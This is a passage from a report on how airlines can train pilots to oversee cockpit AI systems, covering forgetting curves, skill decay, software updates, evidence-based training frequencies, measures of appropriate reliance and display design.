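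The same team taught obscure facts to 161 people and tested them six months after the second session. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Temporal Spacing and Learning*, participants did best when the gap between sessions was 10% to 20% of that six-month delay, which is again 18 to 36 days.

Suppose an airline teaches its pilots about a new traffic detector in January and doesn't mention it again until their next simulator session in July. These results suggest adding a short review in February, where pilots could try to recall the detector's limits before seeing the answers. The exact date isn't critical, since pilots need the knowledge on every flight rather than on one test day.

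This advice rests on research with simple material. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 317 experiments, but it acknowledges that research has concentrated on word lists and that some people doubt whether spacing helps complex learning at all. The findings apply fairly well to memorising a list of conditions in which a detector performs poorly, but much less to deciding how often crews should practise noticing a wrong output during a busy approach.

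### Why normal flying doesn't refresh knowledge of rare failures

One might expect pilots to stay current simply by using a system every day. Daily use does keep them familiar with its controls and ordinary outputs, but hardly ever shows them a serious error. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses and a pilot uses it 600 times a year, the chance of meeting at least one failure in a year is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{600} \approx 0.058$$

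About 6% of pilots would encounter a failure in a given year, and about 16% would within three years. After 30 years, roughly one pilot in six would still never have encountered one.

Those figures cover failures of any kind. If five different kinds are equally common, the chance of meeting a particular one in a year is only 1.2%. This matters because, in the Berlin experiments with students, practice with one kind of failure helped little with another.

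Even pilots who encounter a failure may not notice it, for instance when a traffic detector misses an aircraft that they don't see either. Rules on recent experience generally require American and European airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which they can easily do without seeing a wrong output. So airlines have to expose pilots to these failures in training.

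### Skills that pilots stop using

Overriding the AI only helps if the crew can then do the task themselves. If they reject a recommended diversion, they have to compare the weather, runways and fuel at several airports, perhaps for the first time in months. If they disconnect a landing system, they have to fly the approach or the go-around.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which of these skills pilots retain after years of flying with conventional automation. Sixteen airline pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. All had trained thoroughly on basic instruments early in their careers, but only two still sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director's steering guidance off.

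Most pilots could still control the aircraft well. They left the assigned course on only one of 48 occasions when flying arrivals without either aid, but strayed more than ten knots from the assigned speed on seven.

Pilots sometimes made more errors with partial automation than with none. In go-arounds, they made speed errors on 12 of 32 occasions when they steered by hand but kept the flight director and autothrottle on, compared with two of 32 when they flew on basic instruments. Casner and colleagues suggest that similar errors during arrivals may occur because pilots don't understand well how the autothrottle behaves without the autopilot. Override training should therefore cover what stays on after a pilot disconnects one part of a system.

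The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and had them navigate by radio beacons, which none of them had practised recently. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 flew to it. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach, six then did not fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. They still knew how to work the equipment, but many didn't keep track of where they were and what came next.

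The pilots also had difficulty diagnosing faults. The researchers switched off the automatic warnings and made one altimeter read wrongly. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. When the researchers made every airspeed display false, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the group set it off four times or more.

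Seven pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, yet they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues think such training may cover only a few familiar failures. That would fit the finding, described earlier, that pilots cope worse with practised events that come unexpectedly.

The study is small, and it didn't measure how well the pilots could once do these tasks, so the loss of skill is an inference. The copilot worked for the researchers and gave no advice, whereas a real colleague would probably have caught some errors. Still, the pattern matches a 1971 study, cited by Casner and colleagues, of pilots who stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skill, but their memory for procedures and awareness of position deteriorated significantly.

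Regulators have mostly worried about pilots losing hand-flying skills. In a 2013 safety alert, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually in suitable conditions, such as when workload is low, and to include manual flying in training. It warned that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. In its 2022 circular on flight path management, the FAA also recommended regular manual flying.

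This is good advice, but it protects the skills that lasted best in Casner's experiment. Steering by hand along a computed route doesn't require pilots to work out where they are, and it may not keep their instrument scan sharp if they only follow the flight director. The problem could be worse with cockpit AI, because a diversion assistant or a traffic detector takes over searching, comparing and judging rather than moving the controls.

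Pilots can practice some of these skills without switching the AI off. On a quiet cruise, a crew could choose a diversion airport before checking the assistant's recommendation. Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots practice cognitive skills more often and say that computer-based simulators may be good enough for this.

Casner and colleagues also suggest that pilots follow the automation's work more actively. When they asked pilots at intervals what they were thinking about, those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors ($r = 0.56$). Pilots who were already weaker at navigation might also be more easily distracted, so this correlation doesn't prove that paying attention preserves skill. The researchers also question how much people can improve at watching a machine that seldom fails.

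### What doctors' experience with AI shows

No study has yet measured skill loss in airline pilots who use cockpit AI. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The doctors then used AI for only some examinations. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from about three months before and after the change. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

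Something other than AI might explain the colonoscopy study's findings. The study was observational and compared two periods, with no group of doctors who never used AI. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the periods, largely because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could be responsible.

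The patients also changed, although the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The two centres that had found the most adenomas before AI had the largest falls, as one would expect if part of their earlier success was luck. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they can't tell whether doctors had lost skill or were hurrying.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but that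 increase disappeared after adjusting for which doctors did the examinations.

Pedersen and colleagues planned their study in advance and followed each doctor through all three phases, so theirs is the stronger of the two studies. It doesn't rule out a moderate loss, however, because the results for the experienced doctors are still statistically consistent with a fall to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

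The Norwegian doctors gave up AI completely, so they knew they had to find everything themselves, while the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it. An airline with a traffic detector on only half its aircraft would put its pilots in the same position as the Polish doctors. Out of habit, they might look outside less carefully on the unequipped aircraft, even if they hadn't lost any ability.

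*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. There is now a contrary result too, so airlines shouldn't assume that cockpit AI will quickly erode pilots' skills. But they have good reason to check by occasionally having crews do the task in a simulator without the system. Through objective ET-08, EASA already asks manufacturers to assess the risk, but only the airline can see how its own pilots' skills change over the years.

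### When an update makes knowledge false

A pilot can remember a lesson accurately and still be wrong about the aircraft, because its software may have changed since the training. For example, if a manufacturer retrains a traffic detector with many new images taken towards the sun, what the pilot learned about how well it detects traffic in that direction may no longer be true.

| Condition | Share of flights | Aircraft detected by old version | By new version |
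|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Low sun | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| Haze | 5% | 90% | 70% |
| All flights | 100% | 92% | 95% |

The new version misses 5% of aircraft overall, down from 8%, but in haze it misses 30%, up from 10%. Pilots who learned that the detector is poor in low sun and good in haze are now wrong about both. They lose a useful aid by distrusting it in low sun, and could contribute to a collision by trusting it in haze. A refresher based on the old course would reinforce both mistakes.

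The manufacturer should therefore report the results for each condition as well as the average. It should also test the new version on the errors that the current course covers, because the software may no longer make some of them.

Conventional software updates can also change a system's behaviour, but engineers can usually list the rules they changed. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in conditions where no change was intended, so engineers have to run tests to find out what changed.

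Some updates need no training. An airline could choose between a bulletin, a computer module and a simulator session by asking what pilots must now do differently, and how quickly. The scheme proposed below would work alongside the formal levels of differences training, which set the minimum.

| What the update changes | Example | Suitable training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects a pilot's decisions | The network runs faster and performs the same in every tested condition | None, or a line in a bulletin |
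| A fact, but not the response to an output | The diversion assistant receives runway notices every hour instead of every day | Bulletin |
| When pilots should rely on the system, or what an indication means | The detector is now weak in haze, or "90%" now refers to something else | Computer module with examples and questions, before the first flight with the new version |
| An action that pilots must take quickly or from habit | An alert that used to call for a check now calls for an immediate go-around | Simulator session before the first flight |
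| The division of work | The assistant used to suggest a route and now enters it by itself | Simulator session before the first flight |

The choice should depend on the change in the system's behaviour, not on the size of the software change. Moving one threshold may take an engineer a minute and double the number of alerts, while a new network might look the same to pilots.

An update that contradicts an established habit deserves more training than one that adds something new. Pilots who have discounted a detector in low sun for three years may keep doing so after reading a bulletin about the update, especially under pressure. The response to the first 737 MAX crash shows the risk of relying on written notices when pilots have to act fast.

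Airlines seldom update a whole fleet overnight, so a pilot may fly with the old software version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon. Pilots in the Sarter and Woods survey reported this problem with conventional flight management software. The aircraft should display its version, and the crew's briefing should mention any difference that matters on that flight. If two versions require opposite responses to the same alert, the airline would do better to update the fleet quickly than to expect pilots to remember which version they are using.

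Frequent updates could also overwhelm the training department. If crews come to the simulator every six months, it takes six months for all of them to practise with a new version. The airline could hold back minor updates and introduce them together once or twice a year. It shouldn't hold back an update that corrects a dangerous error, so it also needs a way to train pilots at short notice.

### Learning from flights in service

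Under EASA's provision ORG-03, organisations should keep assessing the safety of their AI systems, using operational data and in-service events. An airline can use the same data to decide what its pilots should practise next.

The airline can learn about rare failures much faster than any one pilot. If 3,000 pilots fly in pairs and each uses the AI 600 times a year, the airline would record 900,000 uses. At one failure in 10,000 uses, that is about 90 failures a year, while an individual pilot would wait nearly 17 years on average to see one. An airline with 100 pilots would record only about three a year, so small airlines need the manufacturer to pool data from all its customers.

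An airline can start with records of overrides, but these contain only the errors that pilots caught and the correct outputs that they wrongly rejected. To find the errors that nobody noticed, the airline has to compare the system's outputs with an independent source. It could compare a traffic detector's outputs with recorded transponder signals, although these would leave out aircraft without a working transponder. For a diversion assistant, an analyst could check a sample of recommendations against the weather and runway notices from the same day.

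Airlines can also learn from how long crews take to respond. If crews often accept a recommended airport within three seconds, they can't have checked its weather after seeing the recommendation. But they may have checked it beforehand, so the airline should ask them before changing the training course.

If the records for January to March showed that the detector missed 15 aircraft, 12 of them in haze, the airline would send a bulletin straight away and ask the manufacturer whether haze is outside the design domain. It would then add an aircraft that the detector misses in haze to the next simulator sessions. From July, it would check whether crews in haze had stopped taking a silent display as a sign that no aircraft were nearby, for instance by asking controllers about traffic more often. If nothing had changed, repeating the same exercise would be a poor response.

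This depends on pilots honestly reporting what happened. They are less likely to do so if a manager can use a slow response against them, so the airline should keep data for improving training separate from data for discipline.

### Where AI fits in evidence-based training

Airlines that use evidence-based training already have a timetable for repeating topics. Britain's rules, which closely follow the EU's, require at least six modules over three years, and pilots normally complete two a year, at least three months apart. In each module, according to the CAA's *ORO.FC.231 Evidence-based training*, the crew first fly a realistic scenario so that the instructor can see what training they need. They then practise set manoeuvres until they are proficient, and fly further scenarios aimed at their weaknesses.

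CAA's *AMC1 ORO.FC.232 EBT programme assessment and training topics* gives each topic one of three frequencies. The last column below shows a range calculated from the earlier forgetting curve, with fragile and firmer learning as its two ends. The calculation assumes that a cycle is a year and that pilots get no practice in between.

| Frequency | How often pilots meet the topic | Times in three years | Benefit left before the next practice |
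|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every module | 6 | 53–73% |
| B | Every cycle | 3 | 28–53% |
| C | At least once in three years | 1 | 2–15% |

On these assumptions, pilots would have to relearn a C topic almost from scratch each time. That may be acceptable for a problem that gives a clear warning and has a checklist. Wrong outputs that come without a warning would be a poor choice for a C topic, because nothing would prompt pilots to look up what they had forgotten.

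For modern jets such as the Airbus A320, Boeing 787 and Embraer E2, automation management, manual aircraft control and go-around management all have frequency A. CAA's *AMC2 ORO.FC.232 EBT programme assessment and training topics* lists 18 example scenarios for automation management. In one, the automation fails to level off at the approach altitude, ideally while the crew are busy with something else. This is close to the practice pilots need for cockpit AI.

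Recurrent training doesn't guarantee that pilots will practise with AI. According to EASA's *AMC7 ORO.FC232 EBT programme assessment and training topics* (2021), an airline has to select at least one example for a topic and may write its own scenarios. An airline could fill all six modules with conventional automation and never show its crews a wrong output from a neural network. Airlines that fit cockpit AI should therefore set a separate training frequency for AI errors within the existing topics.

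| AI scenario | Existing topic | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Landing guidance that is wrong without a warning | Automation management | Every module at first, then once a year if crews do well |
| Overrun alert on a wet runway | Go-around management | Once a year |
| Diversion assistant that recommends a closed runway | Non-technical competencies, which include decision-making | Once a year |
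| Approach or diversion with the AI system unavailable | Manual aircraft control, or decision-making | Once a year |

These frequencies are judgements. Training priorities normally come from a large study of accidents, incidents and training data, which ranks topics separately for each generation of aircraft, but there is almost no such data for cockpit AI. Waiting for data to show that AI errors matter might mean waiting for accidents, so trainers should start with a high frequency and reduce it as evidence comes in.

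Under the rules, airlines save time by grouping malfunctions by five characteristics, such as urgency or complexity. A pilot who has dealt with one malfunction gets credit for the others in its group. This also fits AI badly, because a traffic detector's false alarm and a missed aircraft might be grouped as equally complex, but the Berlin experiments suggest that practising with one may do little for the other. Until someone shows that the skill carries over, airlines shouldn't count practice with false, missing or misleading outputs as practice with either of the other two types.

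Grading needs less change. EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024) recommends that airlines adapting the list of competencies add new observable behaviours and leave the existing ones where they are, which lets authorities still compare grades between airlines. An airline could add "checks a recommendation against an independent source" under decision-making without redesigning its grading system.

### Short modules or longer sessions

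Anything added to a fixed-length simulator session takes time from other training. If an AI error replaces a conventional automation problem in a four-hour session, the airline pays almost nothing extra, but crews get less practice with autopilot modes, which still confuse them. Adding simulator time instead is expensive.

Refreshing knowledge takes much less time with short, frequent modules than with an extra simulator session. Three ten-minute tablet modules a year would take 3,000 pilots 1,500 hours, while one extra 90-minute simulator session would take them 4,500 hours, plus the cost of the simulators. Pilots who practised every three months would also retain 73% of fragile knowledge just before the next module, compared with 28% if they practised once a year. The 73% figure assumes that ten minutes is enough to restore everything, which is optimistic for anything beyond a few facts.

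Pilots may well click through such modules without thinking if the airline sends one for every system on the aircraft. Each module should therefore require pilots to make decisions. For example, it might show a camera image, a forecast and the detector's output, and have pilots decide whether the crew can rely on the display. If most pilots answer a question correctly for a year, the airline can ask it less often and use the time for one that they get wrong.

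Training on a tablet can't reproduce the workload of an approach or a discussion between two pilots. A pilot who answers a question correctly may still not act on that knowledge, as Sarter and Woods found with the abandoned take-off. Airlines should keep simulator time for practising how to notice the AI's errors while busy, agree on an override and fly the aircraft afterwards. They should use short modules to teach the conditions in which the AI performs poorly, what its indications mean and most software updates.

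For a new landing system, a pilot's first year might then look like this:

| Month | Training | Time on the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Differences course, with practice on a training device | Half a day |
| 1 | Tablet review of limits and warnings | 10 minutes |
| 6 | Simulator module with one unannounced wrong output | 15 minutes |
| 9 | Tablet review using recent errors from the airline's own flights | 10 minutes |
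| 12 | Simulator module with a different error, and one approach without the system | 25 minutes |

After the initial course, this training takes an hour a year, including 40 minutes in the simulator. An airline with several AI systems couldn't spend that much time on each. It would have to give priority to systems whose errors are dangerous, hard to notice and need a quick response, and use mostly tablet training for an assistant that crews consult without time pressure.

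## Testing whether training works, and when the design should change instead

An airline that gives every pilot an hour of training a year on a landing system should find out whether that hour changes what pilots do. The easiest checks are a quiz on the system's limits and a questionnaire on how much pilots trust it, but neither shows whether a pilot will catch a wrong output on a busy approach.

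A quiz can show whether a pilot knows a limit, but not whether the pilot will act on it. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who are designing a test of AI use for employers, make the same point about other kinds of work in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). Someone may know that language models make things up and still, under time pressure, miss something made up in their own work. They cite a review that found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which had people perform a task.

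Reported trust can differ from behaviour in either direction. The students in Skitka's experiment underrated their aid and still stopped checking it, while those in Reichenbach's kept checking after their trust had recovered. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people taking advice from AI, 20 of them with novices, and concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Sixteen of the studies reported how many final decisions were correct, but that measure can also be misleading.

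### Two rates instead of one score

The acceptance rate is the share of correct outputs that a pilot accepts. The override rate is the share of wrong outputs that the pilot overrides. Suppose four pilots each deal with 50 outputs from a diversion assistant, 40 correct and 10 wrong.

| Pilot | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs overridden | Acceptance rate | Override rate | Right decisions overall |
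|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 40 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Rejects one in five at random | 32 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Checks, but is too suspicious | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Checks well | 38 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 95% | 80% | 92% |

The first and third pilots both score 80%, but the first would follow every wrong recommendation, while the third would follow only two in ten. If the outputs were landing guidance, the third pilot would be much safer but would make eight needless go-arounds.

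Adding the two rates shows whether a pilot can tell correct outputs from wrong ones. A pilot who accepts a share $a$ of all outputs without looking at them has an acceptance rate of $a$ and an override rate of $1-a$, so the two always add up to 100%. The amount above that comes from telling outputs apart:

$$D = \text{acceptance rate} + \text{override rate} - 1$$

$D$ is zero for the first two pilots, 0.6 for the third and 0.75 for the fourth. If a course raises the override rate from 20% to 50% but lowers the acceptance rate from 90% to 60%, $D$ stays at 0.1 because the course has only made pilots more suspicious.

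A test can also credit a pilot with the AI's work. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of someone who simply passes on the AI's answer the "AI floor". In the example above it is 80%, so a pilot who never checks anything would pass a test with a pass mark of 75%. A high floor also makes a task less informative. If $c$ is the floor and $P$ is the success rate of a person with a given ability, the task gives a fraction $1 - c/P$ of the information it would give without the floor. With a floor of 60% and a success rate of 80%, the fraction is a quarter, so a test would need four times as many such tasks to give the same information. The floor changes when the AI does, so an airline has to work it out again after a software update.

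A crew that agrees with the assistant hasn't necessarily relied on it. If they had already chosen Lyon when the assistant recommended it, they may have ignored the recommendation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the AI's. Most studies therefore collect an answer both before and after the advice. An airline could do this in some diversion exercises but not in all, because asking for a first answer may itself make pilots think more independently.

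A traffic detector's empty display is also an output, and pilots override it when they look for aircraft or ask the controller anyway. Instructors should count missed aircraft separately from false detections, as the Berlin experiments suggest.

These rates are a poor measure of a single pilot. If a pilot overrides six wrong outputs out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%, and few pilots will meet ten wrong outputs in a year's simulator sessions. Performance also depends heavily on which tasks people happen to get, a long-standing finding that Peh and colleagues describe.

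The rates are more useful for judging a course. An airline could randomly assign crews to take a new module in spring or autumn. In late summer, when only the first group has taken the module, both groups would meet the same unexpected wrong output in the simulator. The airline would need about 80 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the override rate from 60% to 80%. The wrong output should differ in its details from the ones in the module, so that crews can't pass by recognising a scenario.

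### How instructors could record this

Competency-based grading already has instructors note what pilots do, so they would need only a few extra entries.

| Event | What the instructor records | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The output is correct | Whether the crew accept it or reject it without good reason | Acceptance rate |
| The output is wrong | Whether the crew override it before the agreed height or deadline, override it later, or accept it | Override rate; a late override counts as a miss |
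| The output is correct or wrong | Which independent source the pilot consults, and what the pilot says it shows | Grade for checking outputs |
| The instructor has to step in | What the instructor said, and when | Counts as a miss |

The third row matters because crews can make the right decision by luck. A pilot who goes around after misreading the radio landing aid has overridden a wrong output, but the same mistake might lead the pilot to override a correct one.

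A high average score can also hide a dangerous error. Peh and colleagues cite a medical school where many students with high overall marks had missed actions essential to patient safety. They propose that a serious failure should cap a person's grade instead of just deducting a few points. An airline could do the same when a crew follows wrong guidance below the height at which they had agreed to go around. A capped grade should lead to more practice before it affects anyone's licence, since a single event is weak evidence about a pilot.

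Instructors also have to agree with each other. Suppose two of them watch recordings of 20 crews and mark whether each crew checked the guidance against another source. Both say yes for 16 crews and no for one, and they disagree about three. They agree on 85% of the crews, which sounds good. But the first instructor said yes 90% of the time and the second 85%, so they would have agreed on 78% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes the chance part:

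$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.78}{1 - 0.78} \approx 0.32$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these two instructors probably have different ideas of what counts as a check.

Graders can agree well even on judgements that have no single right answer. In a trial with doctors, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), physicians graded diagnostic reasoning on a 19-point scale without knowing which answers came from a person and which from an AI. Their agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. They had a detailed scoring guide and discussed any scores that differed by more than two points, which may have raised the figure.

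The airline should therefore train instructors and examiners before it trains crews. Instructors and examiners should first fly the exercise themselves without knowing which output is wrong, because an instructor who has been fooled by a normal-looking display is less likely to treat a crew's mistake as carelessness. They then need to learn what evidence the crew have at each moment, grade the same recordings separately, and discuss where their grades differ. If a strict instructor passes 60% of crews and a lenient one would pass 80% of the same crews, that difference is as large as the training effect the airline is trying to detect. Instructors can also become stricter or more lenient over time, so they should repeat the comparison, perhaps every year.

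Software can help instructors find the moments worth discussing. Halldale's *AI Makes the Invisible More Visible in Simulator Training* describes Simvidence, a tool under development that uses video, voice and gaze to flag changes from a pilot's usual behaviour and leaves grading to the instructor. The account comes from the developer and includes no evidence that debriefs improve. A tool like this might miss the most important mistake, because a pilot who calmly accepts a wrong output from the cockpit AI may not look startled or overloaded. Instructors would still have to review every wrong output, flagged or not.

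The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA say that when AI helps to grade pilots, trainees and instructors must be able to understand its evaluations, and developers must reduce bias and protect the data. The associations also want monitoring of pilots' eyes, heart rate or brain activity to be voluntary and never a basis for punishment. An airline that monitored pilots without these protections would probably get worse evidence of whether its training works, since pilots who fear the monitoring may perform checks for show.

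### Why flight data are slow evidence

Simulator results show what crews do when they know an instructor is watching, while flight data show what they do on ordinary days, including how often and how quickly they override. Incident reports can add what the pilots expected and why they hesitated. Flight data don't include this information, which is one reason the radar figures on TCAS compliance are hard to interpret.

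Both sources provide evidence slowly because failures are rare. The airline with 3,000 pilots in the earlier example would record about 90 failures a year. To detect the same rise in the override rate, from 60% to 80%, it would need about 80 failures before the new course and 80 after it, which would take nearly two years of flying. A software update during that time could spoil the comparison. An airline with 100 pilots and three failures a year would need more than 26 years to record each set of 80. Both airlines would need longer if analysts missed some failures.

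Good training can also increase the number of reports. Suppose crews notice 30 of the 90 failures and report half of them, so the airline receives 15 reports. After a good course, they notice 60 and again report half, so the airline receives 30. A manager who sees only that reports have doubled might conclude that the system has become less safe. Airlines can use flight data to check that simulator results hold in service, but they shouldn't wait for that data before judging a course.

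### The case against relying on training

Critics of human oversight argue that training is a weak remedy if people can't understand a system or can't react in time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that to intervene in an AI system, a person must understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it. Without both, the person is responsible but can't prevent harm, and everyone else wrongly believes the system is under control. They also note that some oversight tasks may be beyond any human.

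Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a stronger claim about AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. They argue that developers tell users to double-check the results but give them few means of doing so, and that long use weakens the skills that checking requires. This is a position paper, and part of its case depends on agents producing more material than anyone can read. An overrun alert doesn't do that, but the complaint would apply to an assistant that gave a crew three pages of reasoning ten minutes before landing.

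Experts in other fields are clearly vulnerable to wrong suggestions from AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Experience made less difference in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5%.

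These results suggest that an airline can't rely on its pilots' general expertise to catch an AI's mistakes. They don't show that training fails, because experience in reading mammograms is different from practice in catching those mistakes. The argument about time is harder to answer, because training can't change the height at which a problem begins. In the earlier example of an approach, even a prompt crew had about two seconds to spare if the problem began at 200 feet.

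### Giving pilots better information

Some of the best evidence for changing the design comes from an experiment in McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, on a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or its tail, and the two cases call for nearly opposite recoveries if the aircraft stalls. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half received continually updated information about its confidence.

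The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The display seems to have helped them decide case by case whether to rely on the aid, which a single reliability figure can't do.

The experiment compared two displays and not two courses, so it can't show that design works better than training. The benefit also depends on the confidence information being accurate in the conditions the pilot is flying in. Raees and Papangelis say that showing an AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance, but they base this on one study. The pilots in the icing experiment could also see how the aircraft responded to their first action, which is feedback that people judging a written case usually don't get.

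*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports another icing experiment, in which 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches with no aid, with a status display that described the icing, or with a command display that gave instructions. Accurate information from either display helped. Inaccurate information made pilots do worse than those with no aid, especially when it came from the command display. If designers expect an aid to be wrong fairly often, they therefore have a reason to make it describe the problem and leave the action to the pilot, provided the pilot has time to decide.

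Diversions usually allow that time. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 professional pilots use four versions of a diversion aid on a tablet beside a flight simulator. The aid used a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, so it was conventional automation. In one scenario, Hamburg had closed and the aid ranked Hanover first. It did not account for the fact that much of Hamburg's traffic would also be going there.

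| Version of the aid | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Information only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations in the emergency | 6 of 8 |
| Hints about nearby airports throughout the flight | 4 of 8 |
| Hints throughout, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the first two rows was statistically significant, and the result comes from a single scenario. But Zhang and colleagues had told all the pilots that the system ignored anything missing from its table, and the table did not include traffic. A ground course would teach this kind of fact, yet six of the eight pilots who saw recommendations did not use it.

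The aid's hints marked slightly wet runways in red, and some pilots moved away from Berlin because of the colour, even though they thought the runway was fine. A manufacturer could change the colour in much less time than it would take to teach thousands of pilots to ignore a red warning, and that training might make them ignore other warnings too.

The interviews support one part of the training proposed earlier. Seventeen of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the system took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation.

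### Explanations

Explanations might help when people can't understand a system. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 240 people who had some experience of buying or judging used cars. Each participant judged whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw an explanation, and some saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone.

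| | Accepted correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall advice only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate conclusions shown too | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations made people accept more correct advice but did not help them catch errors. Showing people the two separate conclusions significantly reduced the number of errors they caught. When the conclusions agreed, people took this as proof that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether it was. When the conclusions disagreed, people behaved as if they hadn't seen them.

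A single score would have hidden this. Participants with both features made the right decision 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those with neither, but their $D$ was almost the same (0.13 compared with 0.12). They were mostly just more willing to agree with an AI that was usually right, and someone who accepted everything it suggested would have scored 75%.

Pilots know far more about approaches than these participants did about cars, and in a cockpit a disagreement between two sources often does mean something is wrong. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for reliability. That would suit a landing system that compares a camera with satellite positioning, though nobody has tested it there. Explanations may also work better when people have to do something with them. *First Impressions* (2026)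 cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved decisions.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Designers can also hide the AI's recommendation until the pilot has made a choice. Some pilots in Zhang's study suggested this, and one compared it to a captain who asks for the first officer's opinion before giving their own, so that the first officer doesn't simply agree. Raees and Papangelis list such "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, among the measures that improved reliance. People tend to like it less, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026), so an airline that judged it by a satisfaction survey might drop a measure that works.

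Newer results from medicine are less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 doctors worked on difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by about nine percentage points. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored before consulting the AI.

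The AI alone scored 87%, so doctors gained by moving towards its answers. The trial didn't report separately how they handled its mistakes, so it provides little evidence about the override rate. It does show that deciding first can lead to worse results when the AI is better than the person.

The trial also revealed a problem that cockpit designers could easily repeat. Doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but saw signs that it didn't. An assistant that has been given the crew's choice may tend to recommend the same thing, and the crew would take the match as confirmation. The assistant should therefore produce its recommendation before it receives the crew's choice.

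Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't fully protect people from a wrong answer either. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that specialists estimating quantities in tissue samples shifted their final estimates towards the AI's advice even after making an independent assessment. On average, they gave the advice almost as much weight as their own first judgement. They did this whether the advice made the estimate better or worse, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

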